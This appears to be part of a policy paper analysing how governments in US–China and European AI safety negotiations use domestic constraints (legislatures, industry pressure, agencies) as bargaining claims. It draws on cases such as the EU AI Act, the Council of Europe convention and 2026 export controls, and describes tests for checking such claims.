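Xi's case is good evidence for Putnam's view. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has dismissed many of the country's most senior military commanders. His government also overrides companies. In April 2026 it reportedly moved to block Meta from buying Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, according to the Maxwell School. When the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese oil refineries, the Chinese government ordered companies not to comply, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government with this much control over its firms would struggle to claim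 that they could veto testing rules.

Political scientists have raised two main objections to the idea that autocrats face no domestic pressure. One is that leaders of many autocracies depend on other members of the regime, who can punish them for backing down, as Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs and Regime Type* (2008). Khrushchev's colleagues removed him a year after the test ban treaty, though for many reasons besides foreign policy. The argument fits a leadership with strong rivals better than it fits Xi's. It also has little value in negotiations unless the other government can see who the insiders are and what they want, and foreign officials know very little about debates at the top of the Chinese Communist Party.

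The other objection comes from Jessica Chen Weiss, who studied nationalist protests in China. China allowed demonstrations in 1999 after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001 after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss argues that allowing a protest is a believable signal because crowds are dangerous for the government and hard to send home if it then makes concessions. Preventing one signals that the government wants to settle. An autocracy can therefore choose to constrain itself publicly by permitting a protest.

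This could matter for chip controls, which Chinese nationalists can easily see as an attempt to hold the country back. It is less likely to matter for testing methods or incident reports. Resistance to those would more probably come from ministries and security agencies, which object in private, so a Chinese negotiator who cited their objections would have no public evidence of them.

Xi has the power to approve an agreement, but his officials may not be able to carry it out. Responsibility for the Chinese side of the talks moved from a foreign ministry department in 2024 to a vice-premier responsible for the economy in 2026. The agencies that would report an AI incident include the internet regulator and the security ministries, and Asia Society found that none of them has clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. An emergency channel can also fail because the agency at one end will not use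 it, as happened in 2023 when the defence ministry refused to take the American call. If the new AI channel fails in the same way, American officials will not know whether Xi ordered the silence or an agency was protecting its secrets.

Chinese firms are the hardest group to assess because their interests are so close to the government's policy. Many Chinese developers release the weights of their best models for anyone to download, and Xi has supported open models. A rule requiring long tests before release would hurt those developers and weaken what China can offer the 29 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 to share the technology with developing countries. A Chinese refusal to accept such a rule could reflect pressure from the companies, but the government would also have its own reasons to refuse.

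Chinese commentators have not described these groups as obstacles. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed the Beijing summit for making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. Such public support is weak evidence that ratifiers favor the talks, because an agency that opposed them would be unlikely to say so in print once Xi had endorsed them.

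### The Treasury secretary as lead negotiator

The United States sent national security and technology officials to Geneva in 2024 and has put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the talks in 2026. On the public record, Bessent does not resemble the hawkish envoy in strategic delegation models. He proposed the alert channel, raised the idea of exchanging testing methods and announced the understanding on military AI, while the president who appointed him was rejecting guardrails. If the two differ at all, Bessent appears to want an agreement more than the president does.

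Bessent's own views are hard to read, however. In November he said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, an argument close to Trump's. He also said that the whole administration was committed to following the president's instructions. An envoy who simply carries out instructions is not a strategic delegate, because his preferences do not affect the result.

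A more ordinary explanation for the choice of Bessent is that he was already negotiating with He Lifeng over tariffs, and the two teams took up AI at the same meetings. A president who wanted to add a subject quickly would use the officials already talking. Showing that Trump picked Bessent for bargaining reasons would require evidence that he rejected another candidate for lead negotiator because of how China would react.

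The choice of negotiator affects which bargains are easy to make. A Treasury secretary negotiating tariffs and investment can offer China concessions in those areas in return for a commitment on AI, which diplomats limited to AI safety could not do. These concessions would serve as the side payments in the delegation models and would have the same drawback of rewarding a government for seeming less interested in safety.

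Bessent has less control over what an AI agreement would require. The Commerce Department decides which chips China can buy and houses the government's centre for testing AI models, while the Pentagon would have to apply any rule on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent had spoken openly of his department's differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. If Bessent promises China something that the Commerce Department then resists, the failure could look like involuntary defection. But both secretaries work for Trump, who could settle the dispute quickly, so China would have reason to treat continued resistance as the president's decision.

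## Industry pressure as a reason to refuse AI safety commitments

Companies can make an agreement damaging for the government that signs it, but they cannot block it, as a legislature can by voting against it. A government that cites industry pressure is therefore giving a reason it may not want to sign, rather than showing that it is unable to.

In the burden example, suppose A's largest AI developer will move abroad if A accepts a burden above 45. This threat works like a leader's public pledge. B does better to settle for 45 only if A would lose more than 25 units from the developer's departure. If the loss is smaller, B can still get more than 45. An industry's objections therefore limit what a government can accept only if the companies can do the government enough damage.

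### How companies raise the price

Lobbying works best before talks begin, when a government is still forming its position. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated that 78 percent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Once talks begin, the other side may not be able to tell which parts of a government's position came from companies.

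Campaign money can work as a threat. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. A legislator who fears that such a group will fund an opponent may vote against a safety bill even if the group never spends money in the district.

A company's threat to relocate is more credible against some rules than others. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, so a French developer that moved to California would still have to comply or give up its European customers. A limit on training is easier to escape, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. The threat also depends on whether other countries have the same limit. American developers could threaten to leave if only the United States limited training,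 but they would have far fewer options if China and America's allies accepted the same limit.

Governments also need companies' knowledge and cooperation. The EU's code of practice tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups found large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting. Once an agreement is in force, inspectors need developers to hand over models and explain how they work. If a developer cooperates slowly, its government can appear to be breaking its word.

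### The EU AI Act in late 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put obligations on the developers of foundation models in the AI Act. About 150 European companies responded with an open letter claiming that the Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became the main lobbyist for the French AI startup Mistral. As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if Europe's rules ended up different from America's.

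The companies wanted the law to cover uses of AI but not the underlying models. Aleph Alpha, a German startup, made this argument in lobbying papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl. Fifteen trade associations led by CCIA Europe asked for the same thing. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. After a dinner with President Macron, the founder of the French startup Dust wrote that Macron had announced something based on the founder's suggestion within a week.

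The governments adopted much the same argument. On 17 November Macron said the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", as Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) reported. The next day France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which called for rules that foster "innovation and competition". The table compares the joint paper's proposals, as described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, with the deal that the Parliament and the governments reached in December after 36 hours of talks.

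| | Joint paper, 18 November 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules for models | Code of conduct | Binding law |
| All general-purpose models | Published technical information | Transparency duties |
| Most powerful models | No separate legal duties | Further duties above a threshold of training computation |
| Penalties | Only after repeated breaches | Fines set out in the law |

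The three governments had said they opposed binding rules for models but then accepted some. Macron disliked the law but could accept it. Three days after the deal, he told an audience in Toulouse that it was "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). Under EU voting rules, the three governments could have blocked the Act with the support of just one more, but the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text in February 2024.

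Their opposition still won concessions. Kai Zenner, a Parliament adviser, told IAPP that when the Parliament's team walked out of a meeting in November, he would have put the chance of agreement at 10 percent at most. The final text dropped most of the obligations the Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, such as checks on fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory says only one existing system, GPT-4, was above the threshold for the stricter duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable". The episode shows that France and Germany could accept binding rules, but not that they would have accepted the Parliament's version.

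It is also doubtful that the companies constrained the governments. Mistral was seven months old when the talks ended and had 22 employees, so it could not have threatened to cut many jobs. Its influence came from what the French government hoped it would become. If Macron resisted the rules because he wanted a French rival to OpenAI, he was pursuing his own industrial policy, and a counterpart would have had to persuade him rather than Mistral.

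Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, offers another explanation for the Act's near failure. The Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject, but as AI became politically important, decisions moved up from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government. These leaders had little reason to trust compromises that officials had made with other priorities in mind. This explanation is compatible with successful lobbying, since the startups had unusually good access to those leaders.

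Later events weakened the argument about sovereignty. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and agreed to distribute Mistral's models. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying to soften the law. European businesses were also divided over regulation. According to Fortune (2023), the creative industries wanted rules for foundation models because they hoped to learn whose work the developers had used.

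### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Companies seem to have had less influence on the American position on the Council of Europe's convention. Three American technology trade groups did write to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January 2024, during the meeting at which the United States and its allies threatened not to sign. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), they urged him to refuse binding standards for private companies because Congress was still debating its own rules. They also complained that five of the six companies the EU had singled out under its Digital Markets Act were American.

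But this letter came too late to explain the American position, since Hoxtell reports that American negotiators had refused duties on private companies from the beginning. Industry representatives at the talks said little, and far fewer of them attended after a draft appeared in July 2023, because they already expected the treaty to create no new duties for them. Their silence does not prove that they lacked influence, since companies have little reason to lobby a government that already agrees with them.

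The American position closely followed the limits of the president's legal authority. The negotiators accepted duties on companies that act for public agencies, where Congress had already granted the necessary powers, and refused them for everyone else. A government using Congress merely as an excuse would have had less reason to make that distinction.

The legal limit on presidential power was real, but it did not require the opt-in clause that US negotiators insisted on. Under the opt-out clause that the EU preferred, the United States could have signed the treaty and exempted its companies. According to Hoxtell, the outcome spared the United States the political inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

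The EU was also constrained, because its member states had given the European Commission no mandate on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join while exempting their security services. The Commission could not agree, and the United States gave way.

Outsiders have had to piece together much of this from interviews. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, cites a press report that the United States asked for closed drafting sessions to keep countries' positions private. Closed sessions also prevent companies, legislators and researchers from checking what a government says about them.

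The final clause is a compromise that requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies' use of AI (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. A government could therefore meet the obligation with measures much weaker than the convention's rules. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

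By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. Norway has also chosen to apply them, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

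The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had all threatened to stay out, but they signed. None of them has ratified the treaty, and neither have the other 15 signatories, so the delay is not limited to the governments that demanded the concession. But the EU and its supporters gave up a stronger clause to win American participation, and so far the United States has only signed. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

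### The EU's postponement of high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started.

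In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the rules on high-risk systems.

The Commission's main stated reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. It also presented the amendment as part of a wider effort to reduce costs for business. Anyone could verify that the standards were late. But companies supply many of the experts who write such standards, so industry had some control over the delay. That does not mean companies slowed the work on purpose.

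The Commission did not list American pressure among its official reasons. Trump had threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies, and Leicht judges that the United States had been somewhat successful in holding back the AI Act. The Commission had good reason not to mention this, since admitting that a tariff threat had worked would invite another. Negotiators who want better terms exaggerate opposition at home, and governments that give in to foreign pressure tend to hide it, so official statements will overstate the role of domestic constraints and understate that of foreign threats.

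The EU's amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers. If American pressure had been the main cause of the delay, those duties would have been the obvious ones to postpone. European companies' complaints and the missing standards better explain which duties the EU delayed.

The postponement is also weak evidence about AI safety commitments in particular. A bank that uses AI to assess loans has to meet high-risk duties, but these have little to do with the risk that an advanced model helps someone build a weapon. The EU kept its rules on that kind of risk.

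### Export controls on Anthropic

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration seemed unwilling to impose anything on American developers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump first delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he issued a weaker version that explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

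On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Tech Policy Press explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos. Both models returned on 1 July. Lawfare noted that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

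The government did all this without a vote in Congress and within weeks of ruling out licences. An American negotiator who now told China that the president could not make AI companies cooperate would have trouble explaining the June action. That action also changed what a voluntary commitment means, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products has a strong reason to accept tests that no statute requires. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, calls the resulting system "voluntary" in name only.

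Anthropic was an unusual target, however. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models because the company would not loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Just Security, it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic's models in June, but some people suspect a link to this dispute. A government that can punish one company it is already fighting may not be able to impose the same rule on all AI companies. The controls also lasted less than three weeks, and any safety agreement would need to last much longer.

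A technology industry source told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The administration had the legal power to impose the controls, but using that power hurt the same AI exports it was running a programme to promote.

### Companies that disagree

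On 23 September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments and set up a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

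Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with Altman and Amodei in a television interview that week. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also disagreed, telling the Security Council that open models make everyone safer. He said that when his company was under attack, the safeguards in closed American models stopped his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model.

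These positions match the companies' commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford the proposed testing. A government that wants an agreement can use the companies' support whatever their motive. A government that claims its industry will never accept testing has to explain which companies it means.

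Divisions among companies also reduce the damage they can do, and one company's decision to stay can be enough to weaken A's constraint. Suppose A has three large developers and would lose 10 units for each one that left. If all three would leave when A's burden rises above 45, the loss of 30 exceeds the threshold of 25, and B should settle for 45. If one decides to stay, the loss falls to 20 and B can demand 50.

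Some companies object less to regulation itself than to rules their competitors don't have to follow. The 150 European companies that criticized the AI Act in 2023 also asked the EU to build a legally binding level playing field with the United States. They complained that European rules would help American competitors, but that argument is much weaker against an agreement that binds those competitors too.

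The industry's electoral power also looks weaker after the American midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well. The companies were again on both sides, since Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports regulation. But AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results do not show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money. Legislators may also still want to avoid having the industry spend against them.

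### When dependence limits a government

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known argument that business can constrain even a government with full legal authority. *Politics and Markets* (1977) points out that governments can forbid companies to do things but generally cannot command them to invest. Officials lose elections when jobs disappear, so they try to keep companies willing to invest, often without being lobbied. The American position on the AI convention is at least consistent with this, since industry hardly needed to defend it.

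The June action is consistent with Lindblom's argument, because Commerce could stop Anthropic from offering two models but could not have ordered it to train the next one or to build a data centre in Ohio. Customers who lost access to Fable could turn to OpenAI or Google. But if every leading developer refused to train models or build data centres under a rule, the government would have to drop the rule or go without the technology.

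This dependence is greater in countries with only one or two developers of their own. If France drove Mistral away, French companies and ministries would have to rely more on American or Chinese models, which French policy is meant to prevent. The United States has several leading developers, so losing a dispute with one of them would do it less harm. The same claim about industry pressure is therefore more believable from France than from the United States.

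A government can also become more dependent on AI companies after it cites industry pressure as a reason to refuse a commitment. Each new data centre brings tax revenue, construction work and local support that a limit on training would put at risk, so a constraint that was exaggerated at first may be real a few years later. The constraint can also weaken if a serious accident makes unregulated AI more damaging to the government than a company's departure would be.

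If the dependence is real, B can reduce it through the terms of the deal. B could apply the same testing rules to its own developers, so that A's companies are not at a competitive disadvantage, and could refuse to host companies that leave A to escape the rules. Both promises would reduce A's potential loss, but neither would satisfy a government that simply wants its national champion to win.

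## How a counterpart can test a claimed constraint

A government that hears "my legislature would never accept it" can look for evidence that is harder to fake than the claim. Such evidence can often expose a feigned constraint, but it is much less useful for telling a genuine constraint from one the other side chose to take on, because both would block the deal.

### What to look for

B can first check when A's claimed limit was adopted. If A's legislature adopted the limit years before anyone proposed the talks, the limit is unlikely to be a bargaining device. Denmark's referendum rule, for example, was decades older than the Treaty of Amsterdam. A limit that appears a month before the first meeting is more suspicious, and a limit with no written record may not exist.

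B can also ask the ratifiers. Putnam mentions Japanese officials who visit Congress and British diplomats who lobby Irish-American leaders, and such contacts also show a government what those people will accept. Opposition legislators are the best people to ask, because they have the least reason to help the envoy. But ratifiers can be wrong, or exaggerate to get tougher terms. Symms (1985), in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, told Ronald Reagan that no new arms treaty could win two thirds of the Senate until the Soviet Union stopped breaking existing ones. Less than three years later, the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. Soviet policy had changed by then, so the warning may have been right when he gave it. Asking can also backfire. Putnam expects foreign pressure to provoke more resistance when it comes from an adversary, so a Chinese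 diplomat who canvassed American senators might turn them against an agreement.

Another test is to offer A's envoy a choice. Suppose B wants A to accept a burden of 50 and offers in return either 3 units of benefit for the districts of undecided legislators or 6 units for A's treasury. An envoy with a genuine constraint needs the smaller offer, because money for the treasury wins no votes, while an envoy who invented the constraint already has the votes and should prefer the larger offer. Carter's White House used targeted offers, such as public works projects, to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal treaties. A liar might take the smaller offer to protect the story, so B learns more if the envoy turns that offer down.

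Putnam suggests that a negotiator can prove a constraint by submitting a trial agreement for ratification and letting it fail. An envoy who is feigning a constraint has to avoid that vote, because the agreement would pass. But a leader with a genuine constraint may avoid it too, for fear of a humiliating defeat. Even a defeat is not conclusive, because legislators may be holding out for a better deal. Putnam thinks that motive may explain Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's position on the Versailles Treaty.

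A conditional promise is easier to arrange than a trial vote. A's leader would promise in writing that A will sign at 50 if the legislature consents. A leader who refuses probably has other reasons for rejecting the deal.

B's lawyers can check whether A's government could make the same commitment without the ratifier's approval, and whether it does so in other agreements. If A is the United States, whether approval is needed depends mainly on whether the deal would put new duties on private companies.

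Finally, B can record when the envoy cites the limit. A real legislature sometimes opposes terms its own negotiator wants, so a limit cited only against terms the envoy dislikes is more likely to be invented. This test works only if A's ratifiers want different things, as in 1919, when some Americans thought the Versailles Treaty too harsh on the defeated powers and others thought it too lenient. If everyone in A wants a lighter burden, the envoy will cite even a real limit only against burdensome terms.

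| Test | Genuine constraint | Feigned constraint | Chosen constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the limit exist before the talks? | Usually, for reasons unrelated to them | No clear record | Often recent, or the government had a chance to remove it |
| Do ratifiers confirm it? | Yes, including the government's opponents | Their answers are vague or contradictory | Yes |
| Does an offer aimed at ratifiers change the position? | Yes, if it wins enough votes | The envoy prefers a benefit for the government | Perhaps, but the government may have made the limit hard to buy off |
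| Will the negotiator submit a trial text? | Often, unless defeat would be too damaging | No | Yes, because it will fail |
| Will the negotiator promise to sign if the limit goes? | Yes | Reluctantly, because the excuse would disappear | Reluctantly, because the limit would lose its purpose |
| Is there a lawful way around the ratifier? | No, or only at a high price | Yes, and the government uses it elsewhere | The government closed it or declines to use it |
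| Does the envoy cite the limit only against costly terms? | Not always | Yes | Usually |

### How much a vote should change B's mind

Suppose B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A's cap of 45 is real, and looks for a binding vote in which A's legislature wrote the cap into law. Assume that B would find such a vote in 60 percent of genuine cases and 10 percent of feigned ones. The 10 percent covers laws that the legislature would readily repeal. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

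Out of 100 such claims, 40 are genuine, and 24 of those come with a vote. The other 60 are feigned, and 6 of those come with a vote. Of the 30 claims with a vote, 24 are therefore genuine, so finding a vote raises the probability that a claim is genuine from 0.4 to 0.8, which is above the 0.625 at which conceding becomes worthwhile for B.

| What B observes | Probability that the cap is real | Expected gain from demanding 70 | Gain from demanding 45 | B's demand |
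|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.40 | 24 | 15 | 70 |
| The claim and a binding vote | 0.80 | 8 | 15 | 45 |
| The claim, but no vote after a search | 0.23 | 31 | 15 | 70 |

The bare claim leaves the probability at 0.4, because A would make it in either case.

Looking for a vote helps both sides. Without the search, B always demands 70 and the talks fail in 40 percent of cases. Searching limits failure to the 16 percent of cases where the cap is real but no vote exists, and it raises B's average gain from 24 units to about 26. A government with a genuine cap then often gets a deal, so it has good reason to help B find the evidence.

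Starting from 0.4, B will change its decision only if the evidence is at least two and a half times as common in genuine cases as in feigned ones. Two weaker signs can together be enough, but only if they are independent. If three senators from the same faction confirm the limit, B learns little more than it would from one.

### Why chosen constraints are hard to detect

A constraint that A's government chose for itself passes most of these tests, because the legislature really would refuse, its members say so, and a trial text would fail. The best evidence of whether A's government chose the limit is its history, so B should ask who proposed it and whether A's government resisted. A government that lobbied against a law it now cites probably did not choose it.

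Evidence that a cap is binding can also make it more likely that A created the cap to gain leverage. Suppose B starts by thinking that A's claim is 40 percent likely to be genuine, 40 percent likely to be feigned and 20 percent likely to be chosen, meaning that A has a real cap but created it for bargaining. A government that chose its cap wants others to see it, so assume that a binding vote accompanies 90 percent of chosen caps, 60 percent of genuine ones and 10 percent of feigned ones. If B finds a vote, the chances become about 52 percent genuine, 9 percent feigned and 39 percent chosen. B should concede today because the cap is about 91 percent likely to bind, but the chance that A created it on purpose has nearly doubled.

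The 20 percent starting figure may be too high. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) introduces a book arguing that states seldom tie their hands in this way when they threaten war. But a government gives up less by binding itself in a negotiation over testing rules than in a military crisis, so chosen constraints may be more common in AI talks.

B must also consider that conceding would invite more caps. If the two sides would otherwise settle at 50, each cap of 45 takes 5 units from B. By refusing, B gives up the 15 units available today. If B knew the cap was chosen, and if one refusal ended the practice, refusing would benefit B overall only if at least four more negotiations followed. But on the figures above, only three in seven binding caps are chosen, and a refusal cannot deter the genuine ones. B would then need at least eight later negotiations to gain from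 refusing. If failure also set off the AI race described earlier, B would give up 25 units today and would need at least twelve.

B will usually find it easier to prevent a domestic constraint than to refuse to accommodate one later. Putnam notes that the other side may demand that a negotiator secure "negotiating room" at home before the talks open. B could ask A's government to obtain a broad mandate from its legislature first, or could propose that neither government seek new legal limits on the subject while they negotiate. A's legislature could still act on its own, but B would then know whether A's government had asked it to.

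### Bringing legislators into the talks

Senator Robert Byrd, whom Carter had sent to Bonn, later helped create the best-known arrangement for involving ratifiers early. In January 1985 Byrd, then the Democratic leader, and Bob Dole, the Republican leader, set up the Senate Arms Control Observer Group. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they did so partly because three arms treaties of the 1970s had stalled in the Senate after presidents signed them. The Office of Senator Bob Dole's *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks With Soviets* (1985) names five senators from each party. Byrd said that negotiators would benefit from hearing senators' views "before final decisions on specific issues are made".

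The Senate's arms control observers advised the American delegation and reported back to the Senate. They could also meet Soviet delegates informally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*. A Soviet diplomat could therefore ask senators from both parties what they would accept, instead of relying on the American envoy's account.

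Senators also used contact with the other side to check their own government. Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle* reported that while the Senate was considering the missile treaty in 1988, Armed Services Committee chairman Sam Nunn invited the Soviet Union to speak up if it disagreed with the administration.

In the group's early years, the missile treaty passed easily, and in 1992 the Senate approved START, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, by 93 votes to 6. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that the group's own influence is hard to establish, because both parties regarded arms control as vital at the time. In The Foreign Service Journal (2012), an American negotiator describes working with a core group of senators throughout the missile talks. The negotiator adds that the process did not suit casual involvement, and that interest in Congress rose only near the end.

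The same arrangement worked badly for New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia. Senator Jon Kyl, the leading Republican in the successor group, used the meetings to look for weaknesses in the treaty and attack them in front of colleagues. He also slowed the process by raising related issues such as missile defence. Only 13 Republicans voted for the treaty, four of them from the group. Observers can tell a counterpart what ratifiers think, but early access does not make hostile ratifiers friendlier and may help them oppose a treaty more effectively.

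An observer group for AI talks should include members of the House as well as senators, because new duties on developers would probably need a statute.

### Other ways to respond

Private talks reduce the pressure to make public pledges, but they leave B with less evidence to check. Private messages can also mislead, as they did with Khrushchev over inspections. Closed briefings for legislators, which the observer group held, keep some of the privacy and give B someone besides the envoy to ask.

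If B cannot tell whether a limit is genuine, B can accept the limit for a fixed period. For example, A could take on a burden of 45 for a year, and then both sides would reopen the question. For limits on AI training, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. It also warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend the time preparing to speed up.

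Long stages are also risky because a country that cheats later in a pause may advance faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a rival six months behind, with computing power still growing during the pause. In the paper's example, the time the rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Voluntary cooperation lasts only about 19 months unless monitoring becomes cheaper or the two countries do more safety research, so without these changes a two-year first stage would be too long.

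B can also have its own obligations start only after A's legislature approves the deal. This protects B from involuntary defection by A, but A's hawks can then hold up both countries' commitments by delaying a vote.

Offers designed to win over ratifiers have a mixed record. The International Monetary Fund's revised proposal to Italy in 1977 won Communist support at first, but that support collapsed when the party's moderate and doctrinaire factions quarrelled. Putnam cites the economist Luigi Spaventa, who argued that the unions and the Communists had favoured austerity anyway and used the Fund's demands to manage their own members. If Spaventa was right, the Fund reshaped its offer to win consent it already had. Ratifiers who learn that opposition brings concessions also have a reason to stay opposed.

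If A's envoy is the obstacle, B can ask for someone else. Putnam thinks it is rational for diplomats to refuse to deal with a lower-ranking counterpart, because a senior figure has more favours and goodwill to use in winning support at home. Asking A to replace a hawk is riskier, because if A appointed the hawk to bargain harder, it can demand a concession from B for removing an obstacle that A created.

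B may also fear that the next negotiator will be worse. During the 1954 talks over Trieste, a territory that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, the weak Italian government warned that it could lose an election without a concession. The British negotiator recalled that this card "almost always took a trick", but its success does not prove that the warning was true.

### A test case: reporting serious AI incidents

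Suppose China proposes that each country require its developers to report serious AI incidents to their own government. The two governments would then share any incidents that threatened the other country through their planned alert channel. The American envoy replies that Congress would never accept this. No American official appears to have made this claim publicly, but China could already check much of it.

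| Test | Evidence that would support the envoy |
|---|---|
| Dates | Congress rejected mandatory reporting before China proposed it |
| Ratifiers | Senior members of both parties say they would block it |
| Offers | Undecided members change sides when China agrees to leave security details out of shared reports |
| Trial text | A committee votes down a bill that contains only the reporting duty |
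| Promise to sign | The president agrees in writing to sign if Congress passes such a bill |
| Other routes | Government lawyers conclude that the president cannot require reports under existing law |
| Pattern | The envoy cites Congress even against reporting terms that the administration wants |

The envoy's claim combines two predictions, one about reports to Washington and one about sharing them with Beijing. The evidence for the first prediction is weak. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a programme to collect reports of AI flaws, according to the committee's Republicans. The programme is voluntary, so the vote does not show that members would accept mandatory reporting, but several of their colleagues have proposed it. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Moran, 2026) would even cover cases in which only luck prevented serious harm.

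A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It was introduced on 23 July and was still in committee, according to BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline for AI safety legislation, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

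Opposition to a large bill is poor evidence of opposition to any one duty in it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that House Democrats' commission on AI opposed a 269-page draft in June, within hours of its release. The draft included incident reporting, but the commission may have objected to something else in it. Moran thinks a separate reporting bill could attract more support from both parties, according to PYMNTS, and a vote on such a bill would be a much better test of whether legislators oppose incident reporting.

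The FRONTIER Act also contains something like a side payment to developers, since it would replace differing state rules with one national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork. The change may win over companies but lose legislators who want states to keep their powers. China can't offer anything comparable, though it could agree to limit what the two governments share.

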